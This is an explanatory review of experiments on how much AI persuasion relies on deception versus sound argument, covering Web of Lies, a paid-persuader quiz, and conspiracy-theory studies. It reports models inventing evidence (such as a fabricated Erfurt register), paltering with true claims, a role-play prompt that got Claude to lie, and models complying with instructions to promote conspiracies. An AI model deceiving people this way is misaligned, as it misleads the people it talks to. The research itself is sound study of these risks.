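# How much AI persuasion owes to deception and how much to sound argument

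## What counts as deception and what counts as sound argument

Research on AI persuasion studies how far AI systems can change what people believe or do by talking to them. In most experiments, a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and replies in ordinary language, tries to persuade a volunteer in a chat lasting five or ten minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 LLMs argue about British political issues with 76,977 people. In the average condition, opinion moved by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likens a shift of about that size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

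A shift like that could come from good evidence, from falsehoods, or from true statements chosen to give a wrong impression, and the size of the shift isn't enough to tell which. Working out how much each contributed requires a definition of deception, and researchers use several.

### Persuasion and sound argument

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influencing someone through their thinking or decision-making, in a way the person could in principle resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which openly uses reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They define deception as manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. Some writers, including Simon, use "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.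 The broader definition suits experiments better because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably use both methods, and experimenters learn how much it used each only by reading the transcripts.

In logic, a deductive argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*. For example, the argument "All toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one may have one too, so finding a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false.

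People arguing about immigration or vaccines usually offer evidence that makes a conclusion likely, and rarely a strict deduction. For these arguments, "the conclusion follows" needs a looser meaning, which is that the premises are true, they make the conclusion probable, and the speaker has left out nothing that would reverse it.

### Lies, palters and mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The definition depends on the speaker's belief, so someone who sincerely reports a falsehood has not lied. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional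 definition the prisoner lied, although his statement was true.

Applying this to an LLM is awkward because philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether LLMs have beliefs or intentions. A workable substitute is to call a statement a lie when the persuader presents it as true while having the information to know it is false. A system's behaviour gives some evidence of whether it has that information. Jones and Bergen use the term "strategic deception" for a system that can produce the true answer when instructions or rewards favour it, but produces a misleading one when they favour that instead. A hallucination is a falsehood the system produces incidentally, regardless of what the falsehood would gain. Jones and Bergen still count hallucinations as deception in a broad sense, since they also leave the reader with a false belief. To work out what a persuader gains by misleading people,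 it is better to classify hallucinations separately, as errors.

A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from stating falsehoods and from passively omitting relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A minority of philosophers would call her reply a lie, but it is not one on the traditional definition.

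Most recent definitions of AI deception cover both lies and misleading true statements, and they can be applied without deciding whether machines have minds. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a typical one, in which an algorithm deceives when it causes someone to accept a false proposition while not itself operating as though the proposition were true, whether through false statements, omissions or technically true statements. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the resulting actions must benefit the system. All three definitions require that someone actually come to hold a false belief, so a lie that nobody believes does not count as deception. A transcript can therefore show an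 attempt to deceive, but only a measurement of belief can show that it worked.

### How experimenters measure a change of belief

The persuasive effect is the change in belief that a message or conversation causes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked to an LLM and rated the theory again.

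Part of the gap between two such ratings may have nothing to do with persuasion, because ratings drift on their own. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) admitted only people who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have qualified with an unusually high rating, and their next one will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean, and a control group lets researchers account for it. In one of the paper's two experiments, 203 participants talked with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or American medicine, which showed how far belief fell without any argument against it. If belief drops from 70 to 58 in the persuaded group and from 70 to 68 in the control group, the effect is 10 points, not 12.

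Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the groups differ only by chance in everything except the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues could compare opinions after the conversation with those of a control group, without having to rely on how much each person's opinion changed. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned unsure participants to an LLM arguing for the theory ("bunking") or one arguing against it ("debunking"). If they had compared committed believers with committed sceptics, they couldn't have separated the effect of the argument's direction from differences between the people hearing it. Costello and colleagues had no control group, and relied on earlier experiments in which people who chatted about something else barely changed their minds.

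When a question has a known answer, experimenters often report a compliance rate, the share of questions on which a person ends with the answer the persuader argued for. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which tested people on a quiz with two options per question. The rate includes answers that people would have picked anyway. The researchers also had some people take the quiz alone to measure accuracy without a persuader.

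In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so they cannot search afterwards for whichever comparison came out well. Costello and colleagues preregistered three of their four studies. They did not preregister the one in which they told the model to be truthful, and they label its results exploratory. However, that study repeated an earlier preregistered design and changed only the model's instructions.

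### Three meanings of "deceptive"

Some experimenters call persuasion deceptive when the conclusion is false. Liu and colleagues tagged each quiz question with an instruction to steer towards the right or the wrong answer, and they call steering towards the wrong one "deceptive persuasion". Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, likewise describe an adviser as deceiving people when it persuades them of a false claim.

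Other researchers check the claims an AI makes while persuading someone. Hackenburg and colleagues rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 individual claims. On most political issues this is the only option, because there is no agreed correct opinion on a subject like taxation to compare people's views against.

"Deception" can also refer to what the persuader is told or allowed to do. In three of their studies, Costello and colleagues told the model that it could invent evidence, even when it was debunking false claims. Permission is also a poor guide to behaviour. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was only about 2.5 percentage points higher than when they told it to use facts.

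An invented case shows how these meanings differ. Dana is thinking of buying a used car. Last month a mechanic found that its gearbox is badly worn and will fail within the year, but Dana has not seen the report. She might hear any of the following.

| What Dana hears | What it argues for | False conclusion? | False claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A mechanic found the gearbox badly worn last month, and gearboxes in that state rarely last a year." | A big repair bill is coming (true) | No | No |
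| "It has had one owner, it started every morning last winter, and it passed its roadworthiness test in March." (All true, but the test does not cover gearboxes.) | No big repair bill is coming (false) | Yes | No |
| "The manufacturer recalled this model for gearbox faults." (It did not.) | A big repair bill is coming (true) | No | Yes |
| "The last owner put in a new gearbox." (He did not.) | No big repair bill is coming (false) | Yes | Yes |

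The mechanic's finding supports a sound argument, at least in the looser sense. The list of the car's virtues is a palter, a set of true statements that misleads, so it would count as deception in a study that defines deception by the conclusion but not in one that checks each claim separately. The invented recall would fail a check of each claim, even though it leads Dana to the right conclusion about the car. It also leaves her wrong about the manufacturer, so whether she has been deceived depends on which belief is being assessed. Jones and colleagues reproduce a similar case from real data, in which a human adviser uses mistaken reasoning to convince a participant of the correct answer.

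If the person who mentions the recall has confused this model with another, that is an honest mistake, comparable to an AI's hallucination, but Dana's belief changes just as much. If the seller tells his nephew to say whatever it takes and the nephew reads out the mechanic's report, the nephew has permission to mislead but doesn't use it.

### Why "accurate" is weaker than "sound"

Most studies that examine the content of AI persuasion measure the accuracy of individual claims. Costello and colleagues used one LLM to split each reply into claims and pick out those concrete enough to check. Another model, with live access to the web, then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method, and their automated scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84. The two projects use different cut-offs, however.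 Hackenburg and colleagues count a claim as accurate if it scores above 50, while Costello and colleagues count it as false if it scores below 40, so a claim scoring 45 is inaccurate in the first project but is not counted as false in the second.

The larger problem is that no score of this kind measures whether the claims support the conclusion. The list of the car's virtues would score close to 100. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of what the claims together convey, and they suspect that the two are only weakly related. Scoring selection directly would also be hard, because every short argument selects its facts, and Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line separates selecting them to make a fair case from selecting them to manipulate.

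Judging arguments only by whether their claims are accurate can therefore mistake palters, which mislead with true statements, for sound argument, and hallucinations for lies. Far fewer experiments test an argument's logic than its facts.

### Putting a number on deception's share

The simplest estimate comes from running the same persuader under two sets of instructions. In one it may say anything. In the other it works under a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade with accurate claims only. Then

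S = 1 − (effect under the truth constraint ÷ effect without it)

If the free persuader moves belief by 10 points and the constrained one by 6, S = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the effect depended on freedom from the constraint. S is 0 when the constraint doesn't change the effect, 1 when it removes the effect entirely, and negative when the constrained persuader moves belief more. Because a truth constraint on single claims still allows paltering, S is closer to the share that depends on false claims than to the share that depends on all deception. S is also uncertain because both effects are measured with error. If each effect in the example could be off by 2 points, S could be anywhere from 0 (8 against 8) to about 0.67 (12 against 4).

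The experiment behind S has a weakness, because a truth constraint may also make the model less likely to argue as instructed. In a hypothetical set of 100 constrained conversations, the model might argue as instructed in 85 and move belief by 8 points, but switch sides in the other 15 and move belief back by 5. The average is about 6 points, which again gives S = 0.4, but S is only 0.2 in the 85 conversations where the model complied. When Costello and colleagues applied a truth constraint, the effect of arguing for conspiracies fell by roughly two-thirds, but the model also failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to, against 3% without the constraint. Counting only the conversations where the model complied does not fully fix the comparison, because a truthful model may be most likely to comply where the evidence for the theory happens to be better.

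The truth constraint may also change how much the model says. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), limiting the AI's output brought its persuasiveness down to the human level. But Costello and colleagues report that the *Just the Facts* experiments found no detectable loss when the model's replies shrank by about half. The number of relevant facts may matter more than the number of words. Length is not an obvious confound in the truth-constraint comparison, since OpenAI's standard GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation with and without the constraint. A bigger concern is that Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups of participants separately, and the groups' average ages were 59 and 48.

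The remaining weakness, which better experiments would not remove, is that the shares need not add up to one. Suppose true claims alone move belief by 6 points, lies alone by 1, and the two together by 10, because a lie is believable only among things the listener can recognise as true. Removing the lies reduces the effect by 4 points, a share of 0.4, and removing the true claims reduces it by 9, a share of 0.9. The shares sum to 1.3 because the 3 points that come only from the combination are counted in both. The shares can also sum to less than one. If true claims alone and lies alone would each move belief by 9 points, and both together by 10, each share is 0.1 and most of the effect seems to have no cause. An S of 0.4 therefore means that the persuader would lose 40% of its effect if it had to stop using false claims, not that sound argument produced the other 60%.

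## Whether it is easier to argue for the truth

If people change their minds mainly because of sound arguments, an AI should persuade them of true conclusions more easily than false ones. Researchers call this difference the truth advantage. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, so "deceptive" persuasion here usually means arguing for a wrong answer.

### The case for a truth advantage

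True conclusions generally have more and better evidence than false ones. Someone arguing that Charles Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* can cite his letters and his published journal, while someone arguing for another ship has to explain them away. People can also tell strong arguments from weak ones at least some of the time. If both claims are right, the best case for a true conclusion should persuade an audience more than the best case for a false one.

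Work on epistemic vigilance, the ability to guard against misinformation from other people, supports the claim that people can judge arguments. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for this vigilance. People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies, so communication would stop being worthwhile if listeners had no defence. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who both contributed to that paper, also proposed a theory of what reasoning is for. *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (Santibáñez Yáñez, 2012) explains their view that reasoning regulates the flow of information between people, who use it to persuade when they speak and to stay vigilant when they listen. If so, people should be reasonably good at judging arguments, since that is part of what reasoning evolved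 to do.

Other researchers, who stress the social pressures and cognitive biases that a persuader can exploit, think people are much easier to fool. Jones and Bergen describe a long-running dispute between this group and researchers like Mercier, who think people are fooled fairly rarely, and mostly into beliefs that have little effect on their own lives. Mercier's side can cite the small overall effects of political campaigns and advertising. Jones and Bergen add that if people change their beliefs for basically rational reasons, making arguments superficially more persuasive may achieve little, or may even help the truth spread by getting people to think.

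### Invented evidence and ignorant listeners

True conclusions have better evidence only if persuaders stick to evidence that exists. A liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, such as a signed confession or a study that answers the listener's exact doubt, whereas real evidence is often incomplete or hard to follow. Guilt or fear for their reputations usually restrains human liars to some extent, but Jones and Bergen point out that LLMs don't face these pressures.

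In a quiz experiment described below, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic, had to convince a quiz taker that "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. It mentioned historical documents, and the quiz taker asked which ones. Claude cited a monastery register in Erfurt that listed him as "Brother Luther" and early letters signed only "Luther", and said that "Martin" came later.

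If the truth is naturally easier to argue for, but persuaders can cancel that advantage by making things up, the advantage should return when they have to be accurate. Costello and colleagues found this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Under a truth constraint, the model was less effective at promoting conspiracy theories than at arguing against them, whereas without the constraint it had changed belief about equally in both directions.

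The claim about listeners is also open to doubt. Even crude epistemic vigilance is better than none, so an evolutionary argument that people have it doesn't show how well it works. Listeners also need something to check an argument against. Someone who knows nothing about tides will struggle to tell whether a fluent explanation of them is right.

The evidence on how well people cope with wrong answers from an LLM is mixed. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants moved less towards an LLM's guess when it was wrong. Some questioned the model until it contradicted itself, and became less confident in its answer. However, a model may also argue badly on the questions it gets wrong, so this result doesn't show how people would fare against a model that could give the right answer but argues for the wrong one.

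In *Persuasion at Play* (2025), people who read persuasive messages written by LLMs judged misinformation correctly about 55% of the time on average, worse than a control group. This shows that the messages misled people, but the fall in accuracy also depends on how many of the messages argued for the wrong answer. A fairer test has the same persuader argue for right and wrong answers to the same kind of question.

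### Google DeepMind's Web of Lies test

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early test of this kind, "Web of Lies", in 2024 as part of their dangerous-capability evaluations. Participants had a series of short conversations with a model about simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The model argued for the correct answer in half of them and for the incorrect answer in the other half. Before and after each conversation, participants said which answer they thought was right and how confident they were.

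*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on a family of openly available models, gives results for four models and for human persuaders. The table shows the average shift towards whichever answer the persuader argued for, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the difference between the two shifts.

| Persuader | Shift when arguing for the correct answer | Shift when arguing for the incorrect answer | Truth advantage |
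|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% ± 13 | 23% ± 14 | −3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 22% ± 5 | 9% ± 4 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 21% ± 5 | 1% ± 4 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20% ± 5 | 3% ± 5 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18% ± 5 | −1% ± 4 | 19 |

All four models were about as good as humans at persuading people of correct answers, but three of them had no clear success with incorrect ones. This is probably because those three were bad at lying or tended to avoid it, rather than because the participants were vigilant, as the optimistic view of listeners would suggest. Vigilance should also have protected the participants from human liars, and it didn't. The human figures are imprecise, but even the bottom of the interval for incorrect answers (9%) is above the top of the interval for each of those three models.

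### The quiz with paid persuaders

In the quiz experiment discussed earlier, Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave human persuaders a financial incentive to try hard. The team has written up the experiment under two titles with different lead authors. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

The researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to be a quiz taker or a persuader. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted online with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions. The persuader argued for a randomly assigned answer to each question, so the same partner gave both honest and dishonest advice. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input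 "may or may not be helpful".

The questions came from three sets of 18. One trivia question was whether the *Beagle* was Darwin's ship. "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with a made-up one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. Forecasting questions were about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer then than on the day of the question. For trivia and illusion questions the persuader had the correct answer, but for forecasts it had only the trend over the previous two weeks. Each pair spent two to three minutes on a question.

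Participants received £5, and the 50 most persuasive human persuaders and 75 most accurate quiz takers received another £10. Claude's prompt presented the quiz as a role-playing game that its partner had consented to. It described lying as "part of the fun" and told Claude to always claim to be pointing towards the correct answer. This prompt got Claude to mislead people without any special trick to bypass its safety training.

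When Claude argued for the correct answer, quiz takers chose that answer 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for human persuaders. When Claude argued for the incorrect answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders.

Most of the large apparent truth advantage in these compliance rates comes from correct answers that people would have picked anyway. People who worked alone got 70.2% of questions right. Accuracy rose 12.2 percentage points to 82.4% when Claude argued for correct answers, and fell 15.1 points to 55.1% when it argued for incorrect ones. Human persuaders shifted accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

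People followed Claude's truthful advice 88.6% of the time but were right only 82.4% of the time because of the forecasting questions. Nobody knew the answers to these when the quiz took place, so the researchers scored compliance against the two-week trend and accuracy against what eventually happened. The trend pointed to the right answer for only 14 of the 18 forecasts, so people could follow "truthful" advice and still be wrong. Subtracting the solo group's 70.2% accuracy from Claude's 88.6% compliance would therefore give a misleading estimate of Claude's effect.

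### The follow-up with DeepSeek

The team then ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the 559 new participants, 374 chatted with the model and 185 worked alone. The researchers replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Half of the conspiracy claims were true (such as that tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking is deadly) and half were false (such as that a Hollywood studio staged the moon landings).

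People working alone got 75.3% of these questions right. DeepSeek raised this by 8.3 points, to 83.6%, when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it by 17.5 points, to 57.8%, when it argued for incorrect ones.

This experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the trivia and illusion questions that both experiments used. When arguing for the truth, DeepSeek did about as well as the humans, with compliance of 91.9% against 89.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. It was better than the humans at arguing for falsehoods, with 34.7% against 28.2%. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other.

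These results contradict the reassuring part of Web of Lies. In that test, most of the models could hardly mislead anyone, but Claude and DeepSeek misled people more effectively than humans who were offered a bonus for it. Newer models may be better at lying. The difference could also come from the prompts, since a model allowed to lie as part of a game may try harder.

### Confident wording

Claude's messages differed from those of human persuaders in several ways that might explain why it did better. It wrote about 70 words per question, while humans wrote about 14, and it used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that Claude used "hedges" like *maybe* and *probably* less than humans did, and "maximizers" like *absolutely* and *completely* more.

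To see whether such differences could account for Claude's success, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. They tested word count, emotional tone, and the frequency of hedges, boosters and maximizers. In the model with all five features, Claude's lead over humans in compliance was 7.9 percentage points, about 1.4 of which came through maximizers. No other feature made a statistically clear contribution. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

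This is only weak evidence that confident wording made the difference. The researchers didn't preregister the analysis or randomly vary the wording, so maximizers may only accompany whatever persuades people. They also counted words without checking how the persuader used them. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

The analysis combines honest and dishonest advice, so it can help explain why Claude was more persuasive than humans, but not whether the truth was easier to argue for. If confident wording does persuade people, though, the case for a truth advantage is weaker, because a persuader can say "absolutely" just as easily about a falsehood. This effect may be limited, since people who know the right answer can notice when a persuader is certain of something false, and participants did comply less with Claude's wrong answers as the quiz went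 on.

### How much room people had to move

Claude's arguments for the truth produced a gain of 12.2 points (standard error 2.0), and its arguments against the truth produced a loss of 15.1 points (standard error 2.6). The difference in size could easily be due to chance, so the quiz shows no advantage in raw points to arguing for the truth.

The comparison is uneven, however, because people working alone were already right 70.2% of the time. A truthful persuader could add at most 29.8 points, while a deceptive one could take away as many as 70.2. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future experiments use questions that about half of people get right. Meanwhile, a simple correction is to divide each effect by the largest effect that was possible:

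Share of available gain = (accuracy with truthful persuader − solo accuracy) ÷ (100 − solo accuracy)

Share of available loss = (solo accuracy − accuracy with deceptive persuader) ÷ solo accuracy

Claude produced about 41% of the available gain (12.2 ÷ 29.8) and about 22% of the available loss (15.1 ÷ 70.2). By this measure, the truth had a clear advantage for Claude and for the other persuaders.

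| Persuader | Gain from truthful persuasion | Share of available gain | Loss from deceptive persuasion | Share of available loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 of 29.8 | 41% | 15.1 of 70.2 | 22% |
| Paid humans | 7.8 of 29.8 | 26% | 7.8 of 70.2 | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 of 24.7 | 34% | 17.5 of 75.3 | 23% |

Leaving out the forecasts makes the gap larger. On the trivia and illusion questions alone, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points, to 94%, when it argued for the truth, and lowered it by about 19 points when it argued against the truth. Accuracy among people answering alone must therefore have been about 80%, so Claude achieved about 70% of the possible 20-point gain and 24% of the possible 80-point loss.

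Even the raw comparison depends on which questions the researchers include. In a check they had planned in advance, they dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of people working alone got right. Without them, Claude's gain rose to 15.3 points and its loss fell to 10.9, so arguing for the truth had the larger effect in raw points as well.

Claude's arguments for the truth were not necessarily better, though. People who answer correctly on their own often know the answer, and someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will probably say so however good the argument for Sydney is. Many of those who answer incorrectly are guessing, which makes them easier to persuade.

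An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that quiz takers firmly knew 40.4% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest. They would get half of the rest right, for a total of 40.4 + 29.8 = 70.2%, which was the accuracy of the people who worked alone. If no argument could change the answers they knew, a truthful persuader could correct only the 29.8 points of unlucky guesses, and a deceptive one could spoil only the 29.8 points of lucky guesses. Claude would then have corrected 41% of the unlucky guesses (12.2 ÷ 29.8) and spoiled 51% of the lucky ones (15.1 ÷ 29.8), so it would have persuaded more effectively when arguing for false answers.

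The calculation is a simplification, because some real quiz takers gave up answers they half knew, and some wrong answers were firm misconceptions rather than guesses. But it shows that the truth advantage in the table could come entirely from what people knew before anyone tried to persuade them.

### When people start out equally unsure

One way to separate the two explanations is to choose questions on which people who are right are as unsure as people who are wrong. Jones and colleagues came close to this in an experiment where 123 psychology students discussed reasoning questions, mostly about physics, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the last of five conversations, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about. About half of the students had initially been right, so the model argued for a falsehood with them and for the truth with the others.

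The researchers predicted that GPT-4.5 would be more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but they didn't find this advantage. It persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, and moved their confidence by 29 and 37 points respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers' statistical model estimates the effect of arguing for the truth at −7.7 points of confidence, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −20 to +5. The experiment can't rule out a small truth advantage, but it makes a large one unlikely for GPT-4.5 on these questions. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, so the students may have had less knowledge to check the arguments against than they would on everyday topics.

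The students' first conversations suggest the opposite. In these, the students discussed questions they had answered with high confidence, and they had not yet seen whether the adviser was reliable. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with them, it persuaded 81% of students when arguing for the truth and 61% when arguing for a falsehood, although this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among people who were already very confident in their answers. This fits the idea that people resist false arguments mainly by drawing on what they already know.

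## What persuasion remains when an AI is told not to lie

People who know little about a subject have trouble resisting false arguments about it, so restricting the persuader may work better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tried this in experiments on conspiracy theories, and their results allow a direct estimate of how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on lying. The January 2026 version of their paper describes three experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The July 2026 version adds a fourth with newer models, bringing the total to 3,996 American adults.

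This work involves all three meanings of "deceptive". An AI that promotes a conspiracy theory is usually arguing for a false conclusion, the researchers decided whether to let it lie, and they also checked its claims. The truth constraint changes only what the model is allowed to do.

### Three experiments with GPT-4o

Participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory before and after talking to a model that argued for it ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). Common topics included the 9/11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, COVID-19 and election fraud.

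The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. The third experiment used the standard version again, but the researchers told it to give strong, specific evidence "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the conspiracy never happened. They also asked for logical accuracy, so they were aiming for something closer to sound argument than just avoiding false statements.

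| Model | Participants | Change in belief after bunking | Change in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard model already complied in about 97% of the conversations where it was told to promote a conspiracy theory.

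The truth constraint cut the effect of bunking by more than half but left the effect of debunking almost unchanged. This makes it less likely that the drop came from differences between the separately recruited groups, because if the third group had been harder to persuade, the model should have had less success in both directions.

It also suggests that GPT-4o didn't need to lie in order to debunk. When the debunking model had no safeguards, 11.8% of the claims supporting its side scored below 40 for accuracy, whether they were lies or mistakes. But debunking worked about as well when the researchers told the model to be truthful.

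### How much of the effect depended on lying

The share formula from the first section compares the constrained effect with the unconstrained one:

S = 1 − (4.83 ÷ 11.9) ≈ 0.59

At face value, 59% of standard GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories depended on its freedom to lie. The same calculation for debunking gives 1 − (11.2 ÷ 12.9), or about 13%, but the difference between the two debunking effects was not statistically significant, so the true share could be zero.

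The 59% overestimates what the lies contributed, because it includes the 14.8% of constrained bunking conversations where GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. On average, these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

The average of 4.83 points therefore mixes two groups. If x is the effect in the 85.2% of conversations where the model complied, then

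0.852x − (0.148 × 14.4) = 4.83

which gives x ≈ 8.2. Compared with 11.9 points for the unconstrained model, that is a fall of about 31%. The researchers' own analysis of compliant conversations gives a similar answer. They estimate that the constrained model kept 64% of the standard model's effect, so S is 0.36, and 57% of the effect of the model without safeguards, so S is 0.43.

The 59% is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to add this instruction to its chatbot, since it is a good outcome when a chatbot stops promoting a conspiracy theory and debunks it instead. The figure of roughly a third to two-fifths is a better estimate of how much of the persuasion came from false claims.

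Even that figure could be biased, because GPT-4o may have complied most readily where the theory had better evidence behind it. To address this, the researchers generated the reply the model would have given in each conversation if they had asked it to argue the other side. They then kept only the 740 conversations where it was willing to argue both sides. Among these, truthful bunking moved belief about 3.1 points less than truthful debunking (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 6.12). This truth advantage is small and barely statistically significant, and the analysis was exploratory.

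It is less certain how the instruction changed the model's behavior. A model told to be accurate may hedge more and argue less forcefully. Part of the lost effect would then come from the change in tone, and S would be too high. The model may also still repeat falsehoods by mistake, so that some of the remaining effect depends on false claims and S is too low.

### Misleading people with true claims

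In all three GPT-4o experiments, the model relied mostly on accurate claims, even when it could lie. In the experiment without safeguards, 26.5% of its claims supporting a conspiracy theory scored below 40 for accuracy, more than twice the share when it was debunking one.

They conclude that the model told not to lie was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It couldn't invent a document, but it could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims next to each other so that they implied something false.

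Suppose a model writes an argument that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks. The argument includes the facts that 7 World Trade Center, a 47-storey office building, collapsed that afternoon although no plane had hit it, and that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks to justify an invasion of Cuba. Both are true, but the argument omits that falling debris from one of the Twin Towers had set the building on fire, that the fires burned for about seven hours before it collapsed, and that President Kennedy's administration rejected the 1962 proposal. Someone who hears only the first two facts will probably take the theory more seriously.

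GPT-4o could argue against the same theories when prompted to, so in most cases it had the missing context available, unlike a person repeating the only facts they know.

To see whether bunking depended on false claims, the researchers also looked at the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average veracity scores in each experiment. In every experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose in this group.

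| Model | Rise in belief, all bunking conversations | Rise in belief, most accurate quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.7 | 10.7 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The most accurate conversations were nearly as persuasive as the rest, but this doesn't show that lies added almost nothing, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to accurate and inaccurate conversations. A conversation's accuracy depended on the theory, since some theories have more true material to draw on, and it may also have depended on what the participant asked. A sceptical person who kept demanding proof might have led the model to invent some. That person would also be harder to persuade, so lies would look less effective than they were. The bias could equally run the other way if the theories with the best true evidence were easier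 to promote for other reasons.

An average accuracy score can hide an important lie, too. If nine claims in a conversation score 95 and the tenth, a made-up confession, scores 5, the average is 86. The conversation looks accurate, although the confession may be what changed the person's mind. The groups are also small, with 94 to 132 conversations in each.

The third experiment is the stronger evidence for paltering because the researchers changed the instruction themselves and belief still rose. The effect of about 8 points in the compliant conversations is too large to dismiss, even if those conversations included a few false claims.

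Developers may also be making paltering more common without intending to. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training LLMs using people's ratings of their replies, made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Prompting a model to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering. Neither finding concerns conspiracy theories in particular, but both suggest that a model can learn to mislead with true statements without anyone asking it to.

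### Newer models and the one that refused

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most advanced available at the time. The researchers left the companies' safety settings in place but allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to promote the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations where it complied | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
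|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
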